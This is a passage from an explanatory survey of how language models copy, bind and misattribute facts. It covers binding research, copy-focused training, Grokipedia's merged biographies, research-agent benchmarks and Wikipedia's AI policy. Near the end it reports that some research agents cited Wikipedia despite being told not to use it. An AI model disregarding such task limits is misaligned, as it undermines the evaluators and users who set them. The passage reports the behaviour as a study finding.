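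Training BART with swapped-name summaries as incorrect examples raised its score on an automatic fact checker only slightly, from 33.1 to 33.3 on XSum and from 50.9 to 51.1 on CNN/*Daily Mail*. Human judges assessed a different version, which used the generator's own low-confidence summaries as the incorrect examples. They found its XSum summaries more accurate than ordinary BART's in 31 per cent of cases and less accurate in 7 per cent. This gain is clearer than any shown for SpanCopy, whose accuracy nobody judged, but it isn't evidence for training on swapped names.

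### Corrections to Wikipedia text

SpanCopy, RFEC and the BART corrector were tested on news or scientific papers. *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification* (Shah, Schuster and Barzilay, 2019) comes closest to testing copying on Wikipedia text. Its system updates an outdated sentence to agree with a new claim. One network deletes the words that conflict with the claim. A pointer-generator then fills the gaps, using separate encoders for the claim and the rest of the sentence, and can copy from both.

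On 201 examples, the system scored 31.5 on SARI, which compares the words it kept, added and deleted with those in a human revision. A version without copying scored 15.1, and Shah and colleagues observe that it produced other words where it should have copied the new facts. That version also seems to have received the original sentence with nothing deleted, so copying may not account for the whole difference. SARI measures word overlap, but human raters also gave the full system 4.0 out of 5 for agreement with the claim, compared with 4.7 for human revisions.

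In one example, the original sentence says that the film producer Albert S. Ruddy was born on 28 March 1940 and is Canadian-born, and the claim gives his birth year as 1930. The system corrected the year but wrote "born December 18, 1930" and called him "Chinese-born". The deletion step had removed the day, month and nationality as well as the year, and the generator invented replacements. In a check of 151 sentence pairs, only 27 per cent of the words that the network deleted needed to be deleted.

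*Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021) reports that its best system trained without human-written corrections fixed 24 per cent of claims, using evidence retrieved from Wikipedia. An earlier version, *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2020), explains that people, not machines, wrote the claims by altering the meaning of facts from Wikipedia. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) describes a system that corrects similar claims by generating questions about them and finding the answers in the evidence, much as SpanFact does with names.

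Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, did test a corrector on generated biographies. Chatbots had written these from memory, without a source document. The corrector, FAVA, learned from about 35,000 passages, most of them based on Wikipedia, into which other language models had inserted errors. It retrieves five Wikipedia passages and then rewrites or deletes whatever they don't support. The scores estimate the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports:

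| Biographies written by | Before editing | Edited by FAVA | Edited by ChatGPT with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 66.7 | 70.0 | 62.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 42.5 | 51.8 | 43.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | 38.8 | 43.2 | 39.2 |

FAVA raised the scores of all three sets, though deleting doubtful statements can raise a score as effectively as correcting them. ChatGPT's edits made its own biographies less accurate, and without the retrieved passages its score fell further, to 58.6.

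In a separate comparison on the Alpaca 13B biographies, Mishra and colleagues found that FAVA scored 44.2 with one retrieved passage and 47.0 with five. The score rose to 50.1 when they made sure that one of the five was the introduction to the person's own Wikipedia article.

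## Copying and quoting in current language models

Current language models have no separate copy mechanism, but they can use attention alone to reproduce a name such as "Ingrid Moe Dahl" from a source they have never seen before. Attaching the name to the right fact is harder. Since 2023, researchers have tried to improve accuracy by making models copy more of the source, quote it exactly, or insert its values by reference. These methods preserve the source's wording more reliably than its meaning.

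### How attention copies a name

A current model receives its instructions and the source together as a prompt, and its output continues that text. Its vocabulary consists of pieces of words, so it can spell any name, but to copy one it has to find the right pieces in the prompt. The pointer-generator used one set of attention weights, which also served as copying probabilities. A current model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, each of which has its own weights and can move information from one token's vector to another's.

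Some of them, called induction heads, specialise in continuing a sequence that has already occurred. Suppose the source contains "Ingrid Moe Dahl" and the model has just written "Ingrid Moe":

1. While the model was reading the source, an earlier head added a record of the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector for "Dahl" therefore shows that "Moe" came before it.
2. An induction head now looks for tokens that followed "Moe" and finds "Dahl".
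3. The head raises the probability that the model will write "Dahl" next.

If the article also mentions a brother called Olav Moe Hansen, the same search finds "Hansen", and the model needs further signals, such as the first name, to choose between them.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of attention head, which copies whole words and names. They looked for heads that raised the probability of a name's second token before the model had written the first, which suggested that the head was copying the name as a unit. These heads tend to attend to the last token of a name, where models usually store information about the whole name. The two kinds of head correspond roughly to the old choice between copying single tokens and copying complete names, but the models developed both in training.

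The researchers then disabled each kind of head in turn. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat nonsense but could still repeat lists of English words. Without the heads that copy whole words, it did worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy word for word.

Disabling 32 token-copying heads also made the model paraphrase when it should have copied. Given a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "my poet's fiery orb" to "his fiery orb". These changes mostly preserved the meaning, but dropping a qualifying phrase from an encyclopedia statement can make it false.

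### Attaching a name to the right fact

Binding is the way a model links a name to its attributes. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that the model gives a name and its attribute the same internal label, then answers questions about the name by looking for the attribute with that label. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a related signal that records the order in which names and attributes appear. When the researchers altered this signal, the model gave one name the attribute of another.

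Order works well only in short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". A model asked what Ann loves can use three signals:

- Position: Ann is in the second clause, so the answer is the food in the second clause.
- Association: the vector for "pie" contains information about Ann, so the model looks for the food linked to her.
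- A direct pointer: an earlier step has already located "pie", and the model follows the pointer to it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined these signals into a formula for the score of each candidate answer *i*:

score of *i* = position weight × (bell curve centred on the indicated position) + association weight (if association indicates *i*) + pointer weight (if the pointer indicates *i*)

The formula's predictions matched one small model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating every answer as equally likely.

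The researchers separated the signals by inserting internal vectors from another prompt, so that each signal indicated a different answer. In a list of 20 clauses, position was the main signal at the beginning and end but decided only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the one that position indicated. If a source lists twenty botanists and their home towns, the most likely wrong town for Dahl may therefore be that of a botanist listed near her. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because the three signals normally agree.

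Some sentence structures make binding harder. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and tested whether they could identify who did what. Each sentence names its object only once, so the model has to link that word to two people and two actions.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models of late 2025, succeeded most consistently. Nearly all the models did well when each fact had its own sentence. A biography could easily contain a harder sentence that combines two facts, such as "Dahl founded and Vik directed the herbarium".

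A model that gives a wrong answer may still hold the right one in its internal vectors. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models eight pairs of words, followed by 64 random tokens, and asked for the partner of one word. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the answer from each model's internal vectors. When a model answered incorrectly, the probe found the right partner 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice among the eight.

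The researchers then pushed the vectors towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across the eight models they tried, without giving the models the correct answer. But it also made 3 to 36 per cent of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model. The older name correctors also introduced errors into correct summaries.

Errors can cause more trouble when models act on their answers. In the tests described in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), no model chose the wrong tool, but some emailed the wrong person named Alex.

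All these experiments concern confusion between people or objects. They are more relevant to the error that gave Carl Menger his son's birthday than to the error about Dahl's birthplace. A model can correctly link both Bergen and Oslo to Dahl and still confuse where she was born with where she died.

### Error rates with a source and from memory

Current models make relatively few errors when they only have to put supplied facts into words. The largest models tested by Kochelka and colleagues made each main type of error in about 1 per cent of outputs or fewer. By contrast, Wikipedia did not support about a third of the statements that a 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote from memory. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of outputs and the other a share of statements, and the models are years apart.

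Some models have similarly low error rates in binding tests. In the test with eight pairs of words, Qwen2.5-14B gave the wrong partner 2.1 per cent of the time and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 5.7 per cent. The task is artificial and its answers are single words, so these rates don't show how often a model would make errors in a biography.

Errors become much more common when the source contradicts what the model has learned. FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions, includes passages altered to support false answers. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the published scores. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 47.5 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73.9 per cent. The smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 68.5 per cent and the larger 55.2 per cent, perhaps because the larger model relied more on what it had learned.

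Those models date from 2024, and GPT-5 later followed altered reference answers far more closely than GPT-4o did. None of these tests measured how well the strongest models of late 2026 summarise an article. The figure of about 1 per cent comes from the closest task, turning supplied facts into text, which resembles writing a biography from an infobox. The rate could be higher for a full article, which is longer and contains more people and places to confuse.

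### Models that learned to copy sentences

A model can also learn to copy because people prefer the results. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and posts from the website Reddit. Paid workers repeatedly chose the best of four summaries, about 60,000 times for each kind of text. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write summaries with a high reward:

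reward = predicted human preference − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

The trained model copied whole sentences 98 per cent of the time for news and 71 per cent for Reddit posts, although it had no copy mechanism and nobody had asked it to copy. Its news summaries started with the article's first three words 78 per cent of the time, but only 1.4 per cent when the article began with a label such as "Winner:", so it wasn't simply taking the beginning of the text.

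Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and counted those that made only statements supported by the source:

| Version of GPT-2 | Accurate news summaries | Accurate Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No training on summaries | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on reference summaries | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Trained on references, then preferences | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Trained on preferences only | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

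The samples are small, but the gap between the second and last rows is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The versions trained on reference summaries paraphrased more and often swapped names or combined sentences incorrectly. Yet on news, the version trained on references scored higher on ROUGE-1 (39.5) than the far more accurate version trained only on preferences (37.4).

The workers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, so copying was an easy way to please them. They preferred the copying model's news summaries to the human-written references for 84 per cent of articles, and they preferred the article's first three sentences to the model's summary 60 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers had checked whether a summary was copied because this was quicker than checking whether it was good.

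### Training a model to copy more

Long and colleagues made copying a deliberate aim. They worked on question answering, where a model receives a question and a passage containing the answer. They measured copying by finding the runs of words that the answer shares with the passage:

copy coverage = (total length of the copied runs) ÷ (length of the answer)

copy density = (sum of the squared lengths of the copied runs) ÷ (length of the answer)

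If a ten-word answer contains copied runs of six and two words, its coverage is 0.8 and its density is (36 + 4) ÷ 10 = 4. Eight words copied separately would give the same coverage but a density of 0.8.

In six models' existing answers to 839 questions, the models that copied more tended to make fewer unsupported statements. This is only a correlation, so Long and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a model to copy. The first selects relevant sentences and puts them in a sensible order. The second adds linking text of no more than 15 words between the selected sentences. In the third, one instance of the model writes an answer and another reviews it, repeating this until the answer contains enough copied text.

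The figures below are averages over three sets of questions for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested. The faithfulness score comes from two automatic checkers. For the hallucination rating, another language model compared pairs of answers, and a higher rating means fewer distortions and false connections. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency, and lower is better.

| Prompt | Faithfulness | Hallucination rating | Perplexity |
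|---|---|---|---|
| Answer strictly from the passage | 71.9 | 1477 | 42.6 |
| Answer with citations | 74.6 | 1477 | 31.3 |
| Copied sentences in a new order | 91.0 | 1573 | 40.3 |
| Copied sentences with linking text | 80.5 | 1390 | 32.8 |
| Repeated revision to copy more | 88.9 | 1583 | 26.1 |

Copying improved the faithfulness scores considerably, though automatic checkers may be more likely to approve a sentence that matches the source word for word. The linking text made the answers read more smoothly, but they received the worst hallucination rating of the five. They did especially badly on false connections between unrelated statements, which a careless "therefore" between two copied sentences produces.

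Fluency dropped more in a smaller model, Mistral-7B. Copying sentences in a new order raised perplexity from 26.8 to 47.3, while repeated revision lowered it to 21.0.

Long and colleagues then trained smaller models to copy without special prompts. They started from only 365 questions with passages and generated six answers to each. Their program filtered the answers, and a language model ranked the rest. The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares a preferred answer with a rejected one:

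penalty = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer))

As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.3. At the start of training, neither probability has changed, so the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the penalty falls to 0.51.

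The resulting model, CopyPasteLLM, did well on passages altered to contradict common knowledge. The figures are percentages of answers that agree with the passage, for methods applied to Llama-3-8B. The figures for ConFiQA, a second test of this kind, are averages over three sets.

| Method | Training examples | FaithEval | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use only the passage | none | 67.1 | 47.4 |
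| CoCoLex, which favours copying during generation | none | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5 | 77.1 |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2 | 89.8 (trained on this test's data) |
| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8 | 83.8 |

CopyPasteLLM's lead on FaithEval is less impressive because 241 of its 365 training questions came from that test. Long and colleagues left those questions out of the evaluation, but the remaining ones are similar. ConFiQA is a fairer comparison because CopyPasteLLM wasn't trained on it, and there it beat ParamMute by about seven points.

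Copying was only part of what improved accuracy. Where the correct answer was available, the researchers added it to the preferred response and added wrong answers to other responses that copied. When they skipped this step, accuracy fell sharply, often close to that of the untrained model. Accuracy also fell when they removed the responses that copied heavily.

CoCoLex evidently copied a lot of text without selecting the relevant parts. Its median copy coverage was 0.99, compared with 0.84 for CopyPasteLLM, but the expected answer appeared in only 17.9 per cent of its longer FaithEval responses, compared with 37.2 per cent for CopyPasteLLM. Both percentages understate the number of correct answers because they count only exact matches.

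CopyPasteLLM was most useful when the passage stated the answer clearly. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5 to 86.9 per cent. On questions the experts had to discuss, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose only from 48.9 to 51.3 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Encyclopedia summaries often have to combine several passages rather than repeat one clear answer, but Long and colleagues didn't test summaries.

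### Quoting without changing a word

A model that readily copies text can still misquote it. *RA-MTR* (2025) describes a system that finds a suitable quotation for a piece of writing. In one example, Llama-3 had to take a quotation from a poem by George Herbert. It mixed in "sweet dewdrops", a phrase from the user's text, and produced what looked like a quotation but wasn't Herbert's wording.

One way to prevent copying errors is to restrict the model's choices while it writes. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) presents CopyGen, which constrains a model to reproduce passages of the source exactly. In principle, once a quotation has begun with "Ingrid Moe", the model can continue only with "Dahl" or whatever else follows those words in the source. The system also has to decide when to start and stop copying, so it could still cut a name short.

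Another approach builds the answer entirely from quotations. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) applies it to questions about more than 100,000 research papers, using a system that selects passages and returns them word for word. This rules out misquotation, but the system can still choose the wrong passages or miss relevant ones.

The researchers compared its selections with passages that people had marked as relevant. Here precision and recall count words instead of facts:

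| Selector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 65.4% | 45.4% |
| Mistral Small, first set-up | 40.4% | 56.0% |
| Mistral Small, second set-up | 34.2% | 73.0% |

The trained selector gave the best balance, but it missed more than half of the relevant words, and about a third of the text it returned was outside the marked passages. Some of that extra text may be useful, since people can disagree about where a relevant passage ends. The title calls the system "hallucination-free", which is fair in the narrow sense that the system invents no wording.

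### Inserting facts by reference

A model can also leave the copying to a program. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, gave models a table of facts and asked them to write field names in place of the values. For Dahl, the model might produce:

{name} was a {nationality} {occupation} born in {birth_place}.

The program then inserts "Ingrid Moe Dahl", "Norwegian", "botanist" and "Bergen". This method, SymGen, resembles the placeholders used in the Wikipedia systems of 2017 and 2018, but the model learns it from instructions and at most a few examples. The model can refer to any field, so it no longer has to generate common names and occupations from its vocabulary. Readers can also see which field each value came from.

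The effect on the text depended on the model. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4's BLEU score on biographies of fictional people rose from 32.4 to 36.8. GPT-3.5's score fell from 31.2 to 26.6 in one test without examples. Some references also failed. In the same GPT-4 test, about 2 per cent of biographies had at least one gap where the program printed "undefined".

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested obituaries of famous scientists, some with deliberately altered facts. A model read each obituary and answered questions about the facts in the table. References brought no clear gain in accuracy. Without examples, they raised the share of exact answers from 69.1 to 71.8 per cent. With two examples, that share fell from 79.3 to 78.6 per cent, and the share of questions that the obituary left unanswered rose from 5.5 to 6.8 per cent.

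Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports and found that over 99.5 per cent pointed to the intended field. The same value can occur in several fields, and a program that tried to add the references afterwards by searching for matching values was right less than half of the time.

Sixty participants looked for errors in basketball reports, some of which contained a number from the wrong field. With the links visible, they needed 20 per cent less time on average but were no more likely to find the errors.

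A sentence can also be wrong when the value in it is copied correctly. If the model writes "{name} died in {birth_place}", the program prints "Ingrid Moe Dahl died in Bergen". The town is spelled correctly and linked to a real field, but the sentence presents a birthplace as a place of death. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which a fixed template avoids.

### Exact quotations in a misleading summary

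Suppose the article about Dahl says that she wrote a flora, a book describing the plants of a region, and then continues:

> In 1938 a reviewer called Dahl's flora "indispensable to beginners but unreliable on rare species". He called a rival book by Astrid Vik "the finest account of Norwegian mosses".

A model summarises this as:

> A reviewer called Dahl's flora "indispensable to beginners" and "the finest account of Norwegian mosses".

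Both quotations are exact, but the first omits the reviewer's criticism and the second is praise for Vik's book. A program that only checks whether each quotation appears in the source would accept both.

The copying measures used by Long and colleagues would also favour this summary. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, it has 15 words, of which 14 belong to copied runs of eight and six words. An honest paraphrase scores much lower:

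| Summary | Copy coverage | Copy density |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading summary above | 14 ÷ 15 = 0.93 | (64 + 36) ÷ 15 = 6.7 |
| "One reviewer recommended Dahl's flora for novices but distrusted its coverage of rarities" | 5 ÷ 13 = 0.38 | (1 + 4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 13 = 0.5 |

Forcing the model to quote complete sentences would keep the criticism of Dahl's book and the name of Vik's. However, a short summary might have room for only one sentence. If it quoted only the second, the praise would be matched with the right book, but an article about Dahl would be quoting a review of somebody else's work.

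## Grokipedia and other AI-written encyclopedia articles

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles come from its language model, Grok. Many are copies of Wikipedia articles, and in others Grok has rewritten the text or added material from the web. A year later, the journalist Bill Adair read the two articles about himself and found that one had merged him with a baseball manager of the same name. Accurate copying can't prevent that mistake, which happens when the system uses documents about the wrong person. Researchers have measured how closely Grokipedia follows Wikipedia, but none seem to have compared the errors in copied passages with those in rewritten ones.

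### Two articles about Bill Adair

Bill Adair founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) describes a Grokipedia article titled "Bill Adair" that had more errors than he could count. It credits him with 19 years in minor league baseball, 20 home runs in one season for the Montgomery Rebels and a short spell as manager of the Chicago White Sox in 1970. It then covers his real career in journalism, PolitiFact and a Pulitzer Prize. The baseball career belongs to Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002.

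The other article, "Bill Adair (journalist)", is about the right man. Adair found 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Only seven of the 32 seemed to be details that Grok had made up entirely, such as an award from Manhattan College and the claim that PolitiFact began by checking the Tampa mayor's race.

Even the seven are hard to classify with certainty. Adair knows he never won the award, but a web page somewhere may say he did. In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and has since become one of its critics, traced several inaccuracies in other articles to bad sources. Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, also uses Grokipedia to argue that people should stop assuming every AI error is a hallucination.

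The 32 errors amount to one in every 175 words. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. At Grokipedia's error rate, that article would have had four, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

Adair was checking his own biography, though, so his count isn't an error rate for Grokipedia. He could spot mistakes that almost any other reader would miss, which makes the count unusually thorough. But he didn't pick the articles at random, and people are more likely to write about an entry with serious errors.

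Other people who checked subjects they knew well had mixed results. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) found the basic facts of his life correct. Grok seemed to have taken them from Wikipedia, his own website and his page on the *New York Times* website. He found what he calls disinformation elsewhere in the Grokipedia article. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025) reports no outright inventions in the sections on the verse form's modern revival, but calls the entry "dangerously almost accurate".

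### How a merged identity survives perfect copying

xAI hasn't published how Grokipedia works, so the cause of the Adair merger is uncertain. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, found an article that still contained traces of Grok's calls to its own tools, which suggests that it looks up documents while writing. If so, the merger probably happened roughly like this:

1. The system searches for "Bill Adair" and gets pages about both men.
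2. Because the names match, it treats all the pages as descriptions of one person.
3. It takes the White Sox job from one page and PolitiFact from another, and reports both correctly.

Each statement in the result is true of someone named Bill Adair, and a real page supports it. Every name occurs in the sources, so entity precision is perfect. A checker that compares the sentence about the White Sox with its source will accept it, because Bill Adair did manage the team, according to the page. Quoting the source verbatim would repeat the mistake.

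A simple formula separates the two causes of error. If facts about the wrong person are never true of the right one, then

share of true statements = copying accuracy × share of statements taken from pages about the right person

Suppose a search for "Ingrid Dahl" returns ten pages, of which three are about a skier, and the generator takes the same number of statements from each:

| Copying accuracy | Pages about the botanist | Statements true of the botanist |
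|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 of 10 | 66.5% |
| 100% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 95% | 10 of 10 | 95% |

Perfect copying gains 3.5 points here, while removing the skier's pages gains 28.5.

Systems that write from fact tables avoid this problem because each table covers one person, but systems that write from search results, like the one Liu and colleagues built in 2018, do not.

Adair's case isn't unique. Saeed and Razniewski show one Grokipedia article that merges a politician with a basketball player, another that contains conflicting facts from different people's lives, and a third that blends three men called Martin Schmidt. They don't estimate how common such articles are.

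A system can also merge namesakes without searching for anything. Saeed and Razniewski's own system, LLMpedia, writes articles entirely from what a language model has learned, and keeps a list of the subjects it has already covered. If "Dresden" is on the list as the German city and comes up again as a town in the United States, the program treats them as the same place, and they share one entry.

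One remedy is to identify subjects by more than their names. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a knowledge base extracted from a language model, in which every entity has its own identifier and a short description. This would allow separate entries for Bill Adair the manager and Bill Adair the journalist. When the system merged two mentions with the same name, the merge was correct 98 per cent of the time, and all 100 same-name pairs that it kept apart were different entities. Merges of mentions with different names, such as "Carl Menger" and "Karl Menger", were correct 91 per cent of the time.

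*GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents a tool based on the same method. It includes the description along with the name when prompting the model for facts, and lets users make the merging of entries stricter. If merging is too strict, one person can end up with two entries.

Comparing dates could catch some of the remaining mergers, since someone who died in 2002 can't be teaching at Duke now. Namesakes of the same generation would be harder to tell apart.

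### How much Grokipedia copies from Wikipedia

Musk has said his team told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 articles in the days after Grokipedia's launch, nearly the whole site, and 56 per cent of them carried a notice crediting Wikipedia for the content.

To compare the two encyclopedias, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut the articles into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and turned each passage into a vector. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without. The vectors reflect topic and meaning as well as wording, so these scores don't measure how much text was copied. A passage with Dahl's birthplace changed from Bergen to Oslo would still score very high.

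The notice is also an unreliable sign of copying. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India doesn't have the notice, yet it repeats a Wikipedia passage word for word, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Articles with the notice come with a log of the changes Grok made to Wikipedia's text, so not all of them can be exact copies.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, nevertheless count every article with the notice as unchanged. By that count, Grok was more likely to rewrite an article if it had many references or if Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's edits. With those factors held constant, Grok was more likely to leave popular articles unchanged. Hadad and colleagues studied selection, structure and framing, and deliberately did not assess factual correctness.

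The closest thing to a comparison of errors is a set of spot checks by PolitiFact. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, found that Grokipedia's article "Monday" was a 96 per cent match with Wikipedia's but had none of its 22 references. The article on the Canadian singer Feist was also copied, except for a new line saying that her father had died in May 2021. The source cited for that line was a list of indie rock songs from 2017, when he was still alive.

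According to Tuquero, where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material had no references, wasn't supported by the references it had, or made misleading or opinionated claims. That fits the idea that copied passages are safer, but she gives examples without counts, and copied articles had faults too. For example, the copied article on the military term "culminating point" cites the wrong chapter of Clausewitz. PolitiFact also withdrew one of its findings because Grokipedia had been right about the order in which the Nobel Prizes are presented.

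Triedman and Mantzarlis separate the articles by licence, but they count poor sources rather than factual errors. Among articles without the licence notice, 11.7 per cent cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Poor sources probably lead to more errors, though nobody has shown how many.

A fair test would also have to account for differences in subject. Grok tends to rewrite disputed articles, so rewritten text could contain more errors because its subjects are harder to get right. Comparing copied and rewritten passages within the same article would largely avoid this problem.

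Saeed and Razniewski made an overall estimate for 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on Wikipedia. A language model extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against Wikipedia. It did the same for LLMpedia's articles on those subjects:

| | Grokipedia | LLMpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| Contradicted by Wikipedia | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Neither | 19.1% | 13.3% |
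| Average length in words | 7,376 | 2,016 |

Outright contradictions were rare in both. The "neither" row could include both inventions and true details that Wikipedia omits, and an article more than three times as long has room for more of each. The test also favours copying, because a sentence copied from Wikipedia will match it even if the sentence is wrong.

The gap between 1.8 and 0.8 per cent is too small to rely on heavily. A person who reviewed 99 of the language model's verdicts, 33 of each kind, counted only 24 contradictions where the model had counted 33. Another reason for caution is that Saeed and Razniewski were comparing Grokipedia with their own system. Their conclusion that closeness to Wikipedia doesn't guarantee accuracy seems right, but it doesn't show that copying made Grokipedia less accurate, since the additions may be the cause.

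These findings may not hold for the current Grokipedia. By mid-January 2026 it had more than six million articles, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. That is about seven times as many as at launch. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) points out that earlier studies all used version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2.

### Research agents without Wikipedia's text

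Grok can start from a finished Wikipedia article, but *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that are told not to read Wikipedia. It gave 100 subjects to research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. The reference texts were Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which have passed a review against the site's quality criteria. All were new in 2025, to make it unlikely that the agents had been trained on them.

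Wang and colleagues used two measures of factual accuracy:

coverage = (facts in the Wikipedia article that the generated article also gives) ÷ (all facts in the Wikipedia article)

reference accuracy = (statements that the cited page supports) ÷ (all statements extracted with their citations)

Coverage is really a measure of completeness. An article that says Dahl was born in Oslo loses one fact, and so does an article that leaves out her birthplace. (The fact-tuple measure from 2019 would penalise only the wrong town.) Wang and colleagues therefore also report how many statements contradict Wikipedia or the cited page. All figures are percentages:

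| Agent | Coverage | Reference accuracy | Contradicts Wikipedia | Contradicts cited page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 28.8 | 67.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 30.8 | 41.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 29.2 | 28.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 25.1 | 57.4 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Grok Deep Search | 20.7 | 60.6 | 11.4 | 5.0 |

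No agent covered even a third of Wikipedia's facts. A closer look at the article on parasitic ants showed that all the agents gave the general definitions but missed specialist terms and exact figures, such as numbers of genes.

The agents seldom contradicted the pages they cited, but much more often made statements that the pages didn't contain. For Gemini 3 Pro, cited pages supported 67 per cent of statements and contradicted about 4 per cent. They neither supported nor contradicted the remaining 30 per cent or so, partly because of flaws in the test: the checker couldn't open every page, and some agents cite only part of what they read. Wang and colleagues treat reference accuracy as a supplementary measure.

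Contradicting Wikipedia isn't always an error either, since the agent may have found a source that disagrees. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made these judgements, and such checkers raise false alarms. The rates of 8 to 11 per cent can't be fairly compared with Grokipedia's 1.8 per cent, because the subjects and judges were different and much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia, which the judge checked it against.

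Some agents used Wikipedia despite the ban. Perplexity's agent cited the target article itself for 34 per cent of its statements, and Gemini 3 Pro's for 23 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue from Perplexity's modest scores that access to Wikipedia doesn't guarantee an accurate article. But they removed the statements that cited Wikipedia before measuring coverage, which would lower the coverage of the agents that used it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it were free to copy.

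Wang and colleagues collected the articles in December 2025, and developers have since released stronger models. The results are better evidence of which tasks were hard than of how often a current agent would fail.

### How Wikipedia has responded

In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, paused an experiment with machine-written "simple summaries" at the top of articles. Writing these summaries is a version of the task that most of the older systems attempted. The Foundation paused the experiment because many editors objected, fearing for Wikipedia's reputation as a reliable source, so the pause isn't evidence of how often the summaries were wrong.

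In March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use them for basic copy-editing of their own writing and for translating articles from other language editions, provided that a person checks the result. In both cases the model starts from a complete text, so it doesn't need to search for facts or identify which Bill Adair a page is about. The model could still swap a name, as the system that turned Tunisia into Norway did, but the editor can compare the output with the original.

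The rule depends on people noticing when generated text doesn't match its sources. Wiki Education, an organisation that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, uses a detector from Pangram Labs to flag text that looks machine-written. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports a panel discussion in which Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when they have to link a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he could always find some way a flagged text failed Wikipedia's standard for citations.

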